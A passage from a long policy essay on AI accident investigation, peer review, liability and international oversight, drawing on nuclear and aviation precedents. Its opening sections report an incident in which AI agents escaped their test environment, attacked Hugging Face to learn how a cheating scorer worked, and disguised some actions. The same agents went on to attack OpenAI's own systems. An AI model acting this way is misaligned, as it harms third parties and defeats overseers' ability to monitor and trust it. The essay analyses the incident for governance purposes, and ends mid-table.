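Those investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company gave them about 1,300 unedited records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board, and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models to analyse the data.

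Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. They came to believe that an automated scorer would read the record of their work to check for cheating, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical but took part anyway, partly to help the other agents. About 7 per cent of the records contained actions that agents had disguised, although all the cases the investigators found were small trials of the technique.

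OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that the company had added. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the escapes in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's handling of the incident and its plans for repair. OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the report. The investigators could not run the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

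Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the records, because there were too many for three people to read. The model had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They still regard the exercise as an excellent precedent for outside investigation. It corrected the public account within five weeks, whereas the NTSB usually takes a year or more to investigate a major accident.

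### What an accident investigator could have added

The NTSB ends an investigation by stating the probable cause and contributing factors. The published evidence is enough to sketch both here. The probable cause would be that OpenAI gave capable, persistent agents impossible tasks in an environment they could break out of, with safeguards turned down. The contributing factors would include a password shared by many agents, a store through which they could communicate, and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI also restarted the tests on 7 July, after closing the weaknesses it knew about but before the leaders responsible for incidents understood the significance of the message board.

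Several of these factors are ordinary management failures. OpenAI's staff treated the early signs as a software security fault, when the signs were also evidence about how the models behaved. The company has since promised rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. A resident inspector reading the alert log on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, could have asked the question that led to those rules, but might also have accepted the on-call staff's answer.

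An investigator with the NTSB's powers could have summoned the on-call staff and their managers and asked why the test went on. Basu recounts that in late September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. The outside investigators had not raised that question because they had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards. A public body could also have ordered OpenAI to keep the model and the training records, traced events back to May, and published its conclusions without asking the company to approve the text.

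A public investigator would need access to much more than the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, reconstructing the incidents from complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest questions, investigators might retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This work would take a great deal of computing power and expose a developer's most valuable secrets, so the investigator would need strict confidentiality rules and probably its own secure computers.

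Common Dreams reported that Arnold and Llerena have called for a federal body on the NTSB's model that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. They observe that everyone who has examined the incident so far did so with OpenAI's consent. The states have come closest to an official inquiry. In August City & State PA (2026) reported that Pennsylvania had joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more openness from OpenAI, and the Iowa Attorney General's Office accused the company of letting the model loose without reasonable controls. Attorneys general can demand documents, but they are looking for violations of the law. A company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers answer the questions, so engineers at other companies learn less.

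### When the worst event comes first

Many disasters have had smaller precedents. A smaller incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant preceded the Three Mile Island accident. In 1999, eleven years before Fukushima, a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. OpenAI had about seven weeks of warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. These cases suggest that the usual failure is not acting on earlier incidents, and that an AI regulator could prevent a good deal of harm just by collecting and reading incident reports.

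Even in aviation, regulators can find it hard to act on what they learn. Before a helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport in 2025, official records covering a little over three years showed more than 15,000 occasions on which the two kinds of aircraft had come fairly close together near that airport, and 85 on which they had come very close. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first. AI developers may replace a model within five months, so the findings of an investigation can come after the model is out of use.

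Near misses give less warning of an accident when the last safeguard is less reliable. Suppose dangerous events keep getting past every other safeguard, so that each one is a near miss if the last safeguard works and an accident if it fails. If it fails 1 time in 100, there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least ten near misses before the first accident (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). If it fails half the time, that chance falls to about one in 1,000 (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001), and there is an even chance of seeing none. Warnings may therefore become scarcer as models get better at defeating safeguards, which is when the regulator needs them more. They would be scarcer still if a model concealed its failures.

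One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. That may be too pessimistic, since clumsy agents will probably keep making visible mistakes alongside more capable ones. But a regulator cannot count on those mistakes continuing, and for the worst events it would have to rely on safety cases and tests that assume the model is hostile.

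A regulator could also learn more from each near miss. The NRC rates an event partly by how much worse it could have been. Its analysts take the equipment that failed as given and calculate how likely the rest was to fail too. They produced their estimate for the hole at Davis-Besse this way. The equivalent question about Hugging Face is whether the same agents would have done something much worse if doing so had helped them with their tests. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. Somebody would have to run the model again under other conditions to answer it, and no American agency had clear power to require this.

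## Coordination among companies: peer review, insurance and liability

Engineers and managers from other electricity companies inspect every American nuclear plant, as government inspectors do, but in more depth. Companies lend their staff for this because an accident at one reactor could turn the public against all reactors.

Before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, nuclear power companies mostly kept to themselves. The presidential commission on the accident told them to set and police their own standards, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees describes this change in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. The title echoes a speech by Walter McCarthy, head of Detroit Edison, who told fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

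### How INPO inspects and grades

In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO in detail, because it wanted the oil industry to set up a similar body. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. The team studied a plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write up and review its findings. It watched crews handle simulated emergencies, and it judged management and training as well as equipment. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

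INPO inspected every plant every two years and graded it from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president showed the 26 chief executives every plant's grade in a private room. About 40 per cent of plants got a 1 and most of the others a 2. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. One chief executive told Rees that this was "management by embarrassment", according to Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*.

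Weak plants were criticized, but other companies also lent them experienced staff. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, looked at the grades and charged the best plants less. It also required its members to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight.

The public never sees the grades. INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers, but Rees noticed that the reports were very carefully worded. Chief executives worried about the consequences if blunt criticism got out. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and INPO's head later said that discussions became franker. INPO still shares the technical lessons with the whole industry, after removing the plant's name, and tells the NRC about serious problems.

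INPO now watches plants continuously instead of relying mainly on an inspection every two years. INPO executive Jeff Place said that just under 70 per cent of plants were in the category that needs least attention (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

The company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted INPO's pressure to improve. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, including staff asleep on the job. INPO inspected again, wrote to the company's chief executive and met him privately, but the problems continued until the NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987. When the company submitted a plan to reopen, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs. Peer pressure was considerable by then, but it worked only after the NRC's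 shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money.

### Did it make plants safer?

American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. Taylor and Wolak also cite a 1996 statistical study, which found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown had fallen faster after the accident than before it. The risk fell most at the plants that had performed worst. Peer pressure on poor performers would produce this pattern, but plants tend to improve somewhat after an unusually bad run anyway.

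Other things also changed while INPO was operating. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. Mergers put plants under more experienced management, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2011. Some states began to pay owners more for keeping their reactors running, and wholesale electricity markets later did the same. Every American operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare its members with similar plants outside it. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say by how much.

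Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety. A plant that postpones an inspection to keep producing electricity scores well until something breaks. Davis-Besse did this in 2001, after about two decades of INPO membership, and the regulator did not prevent it either. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, the NRC's inspector general found that senior officials had held back an order to shut the plant, partly to protect the plant's finances.

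### Who pays for a nuclear accident

American nuclear operators also depend on one another through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the Act, the owner of a commercial reactor must accept all liability for harm to the public, even if a supplier caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims need not prove negligence. In return the Act caps what the industry has to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe how the money would be raised:

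- Private insurance pays the first $500 million of damage from any one site.
- Above that, every large reactor in the country owes an equal share, up to about $158 million each. With 95 reactors in the pool, this raises about $15 billion.
- A surcharge of up to 5 per cent brings the total to about $16.3 billion. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that.

No accident has ever triggered the levy. Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million.

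The expected yearly cost to the owner of one reactor of accidents at the others is p × (N − 1) × A, where p is the yearly probability that a given reactor has an accident large enough to trigger the full levy, N is the number of reactors, and A is the levy. Assume that p is 10^-5, a tenth of the NRC's benchmark for serious core damage, since most core damage would not harm the public on that scale. Then

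- 10^-5 × 94 × $158 million ≈ $149,000 a year.

This is a small sum for a nuclear plant. The average yearly premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million, and INPO puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. The possibility of closure matters more. Suppose that a serious accident anywhere brings an even chance that the government closes a plant worth $3 billion to its owner. The expected loss is then

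- 10^-5 × 94 × 0.5 × $3 billion ≈ $1.4 million a year, more than nine times the cost of the levy.

Fear of closure seems to explain INPO's creation better than the levy does, since the levy was only $5 million per reactor in 1979. Jack Devanney, an engineer who blames regulation for the high price of nuclear power, calls the levy a "suicide pact" and attributes INPO's creation to it.

The same figures show why the companies needed a joint body. If one owner paid to halve the accident risk at another company's reactor, its own expected losses would fall by only about $8,000 a year, counting both the levy and the risk of closure. The owners of the other 94 reactors together would gain nearly $800,000 a year. No owner would send inspectors to a competitor's plant to save $8,000 a year, but all of them can profit by paying dues to an organisation that does the inspections.

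Price-Anderson does less to discourage carelessness at the plant where an accident starts. That plant's owner pays the same levy per reactor as every other owner, though it would also lose the plant. Critics call the Act's cap on liability a subsidy, because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Damage to the public from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, has exceeded $90 billion, while liability for a three-reactor accident at an American site would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims can count on the money and would get it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

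### Why competition changes the incentives

When American utilities founded INPO, they rarely competed for customers, so they had little to gain from one another's troubles. Public authorities set their prices, so taking risks brought little extra profit. Other power stations could replace nuclear ones, which made closing the whole industry a believable threat. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which governments regard as too important to close, so a bank has less reason to worry about recklessness at its rivals.

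AI developers resemble banks in this respect. They compete for the same customers, and governments want the technology for economic and military reasons. A developer also loses money quickly when it slows down. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* explains that companies recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up.

A simple model shows how competition can lead companies to take safety risks even when they all want to avoid an accident. Two developers share a market worth $10 billion, and each can work carefully or fast. If both choose the same speed, each earns $5 billion. If only one works fast, it earns $8 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Each developer that works fast adds a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost each of them $10 billion, which reduces each developer's expected earnings by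 $1 billion. The table gives one developer's expected earnings, in billions of dollars.

| This developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 1 |
| Fast | 7 | 3 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns $2 billion more by working fast. The rival is in the same position, so both work fast and earn $3 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had been careful.

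More generally, working fast pays if the extra earnings are greater than r × L, where r is the added chance of an accident and L is what the accident would cost the company itself. In this example, both developers would choose to be careful without any agreement if L were above $30 billion. A utility with a local monopoly gains hardly any customers by skimping on safety, so even a modest L is enough to make it careful.

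The model assumes that an accident hurts both companies equally. If an accident hurt only the company that caused it, and that company's customers moved to the rival, the rival would have no financial reason to prevent it. On the other hand, the model leaves out customers who prefer a safer product, and it assumes the companies choose only once. Companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes sustain an agreement if each can check that the others are complying.

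*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a fuller model of an AI race. In the model, adding competitors can make a disaster more likely. Disaster also becomes more likely when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skimp on safety. An AI equivalent of INPO would therefore have to share information about failures without revealing much about how far ahead each company was.

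Nuclear operators have become more exposed to competition since many began selling power on wholesale markets. Taylor and Wolak warn that an owner might keep running a reactor whose safety is in doubt while prices are very high. In Texas in the summer of 2011, the price reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant's running cost was about $15. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would have earned nearly $3 million an hour after running costs.

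### Companies that hold back

INPO is now trying to recruit companies that have more in common with AI developers than with the old utilities. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year, but an adviser to another start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that a start-up will question any arrangement that does not directly help it make money. The start-ups also have designs to protect, and INPO has been negotiating confidentiality agreements with them.

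The liability rules may add to this reluctance. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the Price-Anderson levy, so the owner of a very small reactor would not pay for an accident elsewhere. It would still suffer from the public reaction, but a company that has not yet built anything has less to lose. TerraPower, which has begun building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming, joined INPO as an operating member in July, the first advanced-reactor company to do so (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Others may join as they get closer to running a reactor, but INPO cannot require them to.

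The chemical industry has a much looser arrangement. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The next year Canadian companies launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that industry associations have since adopted in more than 50 countries. The American association can expel a company that ignores the codes, but the programme has depended more on executives pressuring one another at meetings. For years it did not require outside checks.

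Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that American members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that plants owned by members produced about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme. A bad company could apparently join for the reputation and change little. But in a separate study the same year, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership reduced accidents by about two-thirds. An explosion costs the company money and makes news for the whole industry, while a slow release of pollution may do neither. Weak self-policing may therefore do some good where companies already have strong reasons to avoid the harm. AI developers have such reasons to prevent a public disaster, but fewer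 to prevent a laboratory failure that the public never hears about.

### AI companies as hostages of one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and it is the closest thing AI has to INPO. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. According to Lawfare, every major laboratory except xAI belongs to it, but membership is voluntary, no statute gives it authority, and the government does not oversee it. It also lacks INPO's inspection teams and grades. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons for such groups from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to make five recommendations for industry groups and two for national regulators. Overall, they argue that a voluntary group can use the companies'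 expertise without burdening them excessively.

The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that a stronger group could help developers learn from each other's failures. A body like INPO would have circulated a report of the agents' first escape in May, without naming OpenAI, so that other developers could check their own systems for the same weakness. Having to explain the escape to people who run similar tests might also have led OpenAI to take it more seriously.

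In October 2026 Akhil Bhardwaj argued in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the largest AI companies are already hostages of one another and could follow the nuclear industry's example. One reason he gives is that if a company pushes ahead recklessly, its rivals may feel compelled to follow. This is the race in the model, and it gives no company a reason to restrain another. His other reason, that a serious accident could discredit the whole industry, does give companies a reason to restrain one another, and it is what led the utilities to act.

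AI executives do seem to fear such an accident. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* cites reporting by The Economist that they worry about a catastrophe that would turn the public against AI. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) likewise warned that one large disaster could stall innovation. After the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, governments and private groups sued OpenAI and some of its rivals, and legislators proposed new rules, but companies kept releasing frontier models. So far, the accident has harmed the other developers much less than Three Mile Island harmed the other utilities.

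An AI equivalent of INPO would also have to protect trade secrets. INPO can use inspectors from other plants because reactors are fairly uniform and their owners have few secrets from one another. An engineer on loan from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things very valuable to OpenAI. The AI group could rely on permanent inspectors and bar them from working for a developer for some years after they leave, but it would then lose some of the practical knowledge that INPO gets from visiting inspectors.

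Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict competition by agreement, is a further obstacle. Companies can generally share security warnings and testing methods if they leave out prices and product plans. Agreeing to delay new models or limit the size of training runs would be much riskier legally. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and rejected its argument that the ban protected public safety. The joint slowdown that Amodei and Altman favour would therefore be safer legally if the government ordered it or Congress passed an exemption. The utilities needed such protection less because INPO set standards for running plants without limiting how much electricity each company sold.

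Public grades avoid the antitrust problem. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Customers and journalists can use these grades, whereas INPO's are secret. But the reviewers had nothing like two weeks inside each company, and they partly rewarded companies for being open. A company with a failing grade also does not have to explain itself to its competitors or pay more for insurance.

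### Liability and insurance for AI

Ordinary liability law becomes weaker when an accident could cost more than the responsible company is worth. Reddy argues that beyond this point further spending on safety no longer reduces the company's expected costs. This is true of precautions that only make an accident smaller, but not of those that make one less likely. Suppose that a developer worth $10 billion runs a 2 per cent yearly risk of causing $100 billion of damage. Cutting the risk to 1 per cent would save society an average of $1 billion a year but save the developer only $100 million, so it would refuse to pay $200 million a year to do so. Halving the damage to $50 billion would save the developer nothing, since it would be bankrupt either way.

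Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes dealing with this by copying nuclear law. Developers of frontier models would bear sole liability for catastrophic events, up to a limit, without proof of negligence. They would also have to carry insurance. An insurer that might have to pay billions would want to examine the developer's work, charge more for bad practice and advise on preventing losses. Trout presents insurance as a supplement to regulation, and expects insurers to lobby for stricter rules. His companion paper proposes that the government cover risks too large for any insurer and charge each developer a fee based on experts' and other developers' estimates of its risk.

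A levy like Price-Anderson's might give AI developers a stronger incentive to make each other safer than it gives reactor owners, because so few developers would share the bill. If six developers had to raise $15 billion after an accident, each would owe $2.5 billion, about 16 times the levy on a reactor. For the same probability of an accident, each would gain about 16 times as much from making one of the others safer. But Google could pay $2.5 billion far more easily than a start-up could, and a developer that expected to gain more than that in new business from a rival's collapse would still have little reason to help the rival avoid an accident.

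Deciding who should pay would also be harder with AI. A release of radiation comes from a known plant on a known date. If criminals alter a model whose weights are public and use it to attack a hospital, several companies may have contributed, and investigators may never identify the model. Placing all liability on the original developer would settle who pays, but it would also make that developer responsible for changes it could not control. A flaw in one popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, so insurers could not rely on low losses among some customers to offset high losses among others. Fear of liability also cannot deter a company from risking a disaster so large that no court or insurer would be left to collect payment.

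### Whether self-policing needs a regulator

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recommended a body like INPO for the oil industry, but only as a supplement to government regulation. It cited two cases in which self-policing failed without enough government oversight. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and four years later its chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". In the other case, electricity companies persuaded the government to accept a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

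INPO's leaders have taken the same view. James Ellis, a former head, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient". His successor Robert Willard said in March 2026 that INPO believed in "a strong, independent regulator" and benefited from one, according to the transcript of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). This is plausible, because companies can leave a voluntary body like INPO but need a licence to run a reactor.

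Devanney disagrees, arguing that INPO regulates plants far better than the NRC and that their operation would not deteriorate if the NRC disappeared tomorrow. He notes that INPO's inspectors have run plants themselves and have a stake in the result. Two NRC officials have made remarks that support part of this view. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and another official said at the March meeting that INPO had sometimes noticed a decline at a plant before the NRC did. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that monitors government agencies, also found the NRC weak. It counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had not made, spread over at least 62 plants. But POGO did not trust the industry to regulate itself either.

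Devanney thinks INPO is a monopoly that suits the big utilities and gives no weight to cost, so he does not want it to replace the NRC. He would repeal Price-Anderson and have competing inspection firms report to the insurers, as they do in shipping. An insurer that stands to lose money has more reason to want an accurate inspection than the mining company that hired the inspectors at Brumadinho did. However, he would let each plant choose its inspector from those its insurers accept, so inspectors would still have some reason to be lenient.

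INPO has never worked alone, so the evidence does not show that it could. The NRC has been able to close a plant throughout INPO's existence, and used that power at Peach Bottom. The NRC is now planning fewer inspections, which Nieh justifies partly by the industry's good record. If INPO's influence depends on the NRC's power, and the NRC relies on INPO to justify doing less, both could weaken without anybody noticing until a plant got into trouble.

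AI companies would start without such a regulator, and the White House Accord that six of them signed is voluntary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a middle course, a standards body that the industry would pay for. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release, and the tests could become compulsory for models distributed in the United States once they had proved effective (Fortune, 2026). Lawfare proposes a similar body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes binding rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Compulsory membership would remove much of the advantage of staying out, and supervision would reduce the antitrust risk, but neither would settle who writes the standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that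 AI companies should not fund decisions about what counts as safe, and should fund shared testing equipment instead.

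## Coordination among states and the military value of AI

An American standards body could bind OpenAI and Google but would have no authority over DeepSeek or Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers. National nuclear regulators also have no authority abroad, and two international regimes partly make up for that. One deals with reactor safety, and the other is meant to keep civil nuclear material out of bombs. People often confuse them because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, works on both.

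### Peer review of reactor safety

Governments license and inspect the reactors on their own territory, and no international body can order a reactor shut down. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, commits each member to have a regulator, a licensing system and inspections for its civil nuclear power plants. The regulator must be effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Every three years each government reports on how it meets these duties. Other members read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a closed meeting in Vienna. A government that falls short can expect criticism from the others, but the convention provides no penalty.

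Japan belonged to the convention while its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2007 a team of foreign experts sent by the IAEA at Japan's request found the regulator effectively independent and suggested only that the law make this clearer. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make countries upgrade their older plants. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration that is not legally binding.

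States have accepted stricter duties to warn one another. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident two days after the explosion, and only after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify the IAEA and any country at risk when an accident may send radioactive material across a border.

### Inspections of weapons material

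The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to let the IAEA inspect all their civil nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament.

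The inspections, known as safeguards, work like a financial audit. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They look for a shortfall large enough to make a bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. They do not check whether the reactor's cooling pumps work, so a plant can pass every safeguards inspection and still be dangerous to run.

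If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states vetoes them. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, and the board reported the country to the Council the next year. The inspectors' warning gave other states more than ten years to stop the programme, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

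A state can also stop cooperating. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its general conference in September 2026 that the agency had to withdraw its inspectors from Iran, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. The inspectors had verified nothing on the ground there for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June.

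### How military uses stayed outside civil regulation

The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, had no military exemption. As Hatz describes it, nations would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States intended to keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), one of the works Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to react the same way to any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. In their view, the NPT became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

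States regulate civil nuclear energy but leave military programmes to the armed forces and weapons agencies. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil plants. Safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states are voluntary and exclude their weapons programmes. Even a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine. In the United States, an office run jointly by the Navy and the Energy Department supervises the Navy's reactors, which the NRC does not license.

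Two serious accidents in 1957 happened at plants that made plutonium for bombs. A reactor caught fire at Windscale in England, and a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plant in the Urals. The Soviet government did not admit to the Urals explosion until 1989. Two years after the fire, Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear sites but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale.

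But the US Navy reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation. It trains and tests its crews rigorously, and its reactor office can overrule a ship's commanders on reactor safety. The Navy also has a strong reason to be careful, since its own sailors live a few metres from the reactor and an unreliable submarine is of little use in war. The managers of the weapons plants had less reason to be careful with waste, which mostly threatened people living downstream or downwind.

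### What a military exemption would leave out in AI

Legislators have already begun to copy the exemption. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, because a developer can sell the same model to a bank and to an army.

In nuclear energy, the physical process helps to separate civilian from military use. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from its fuel. The United States uses this separation in agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel for ordinary reactors and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI has no comparable dividing line, since a model that helps chemists design a medicine could also help a terrorist design a nerve agent.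 The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned the Security Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

An exemption for military AI could therefore cover much more than weapons. If a defence contract exempted the model itself, its developer could avoid civil rules on training, testing and internal deployment, even though the public would later use the same model. An exemption limited to military use would avoid this, but the copy the armed forces receive would still be exempt. That copy might refuse fewer requests and have wider access to networks, and its failures would probably be secret.

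The safeguards rule for submarine fuel exempts the fuel from inspections only while it is in military use, and inspections resume when the material returns to civil use. An AI law could draw a similar boundary by applying civil rules to a model's training and testing, exempting a particular military deployment, and requiring a new assessment before civilian customers could use any version that the armed forces had modified.

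### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international authority similar to the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems. It would inspect them, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their deployment. The idea has had a good deal of support since. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. In September 2026 a diplomat running for UN Secretary-General also called for states to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026).

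Altman's proposal would give the new body more power than the IAEA has. The IAEA publishes safety standards and sends advisers, but it cannot license a reactor or stop one from starting up. An AI agency with the IAEA's powers would have to choose between two tasks. It could organise peer review of national AI regulators, which most governments could probably accept, but this would do little about a country that ignored criticism. Or it could count chips and watch for secret training runs, but this would require intrusive inspections and would not show whether the declared runs were safe.

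Grossi doubts that anyone could govern AI worldwide. In July 2026 he called the "algorithmic universe" too complex, and asked how anyone could pretend to govern everything happening in Russia, China and the United States together. RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) presents this as opposition to global control. But Grossi also wanted some common criteria and minimum guarantees from the leading companies, and he would work with those companies much as the IAEA works with Russia's state nuclear company. His proposal is close to what supporters of a modest agency want.

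Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because states would find it hard to control the technology's spread, Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports. Klyman and Piliero agree that the spread would be hard to control, noting that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. They propose that states agree to limit their behaviour instead of trying to limit the technology. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, although neither could stop the other from learning to hack. An American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea restricted dangerous manoeuvres without restricting the ships themselves. It also required each side to give notice of certain dangerous activities, and Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting this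 requirement to AI incidents and the start of large training runs.

Limits on behaviour are much better suited to deliberate acts than to accidents. A promise not to attack anyone's computers would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge. The duty to give notice would be more useful in such a case.

### Chips, uranium and copies

Most proposals for international inspection focus on chips, because a developer needs advanced chips to train a frontier model, much as a state needs enriched uranium or plutonium to make a bomb.

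| | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
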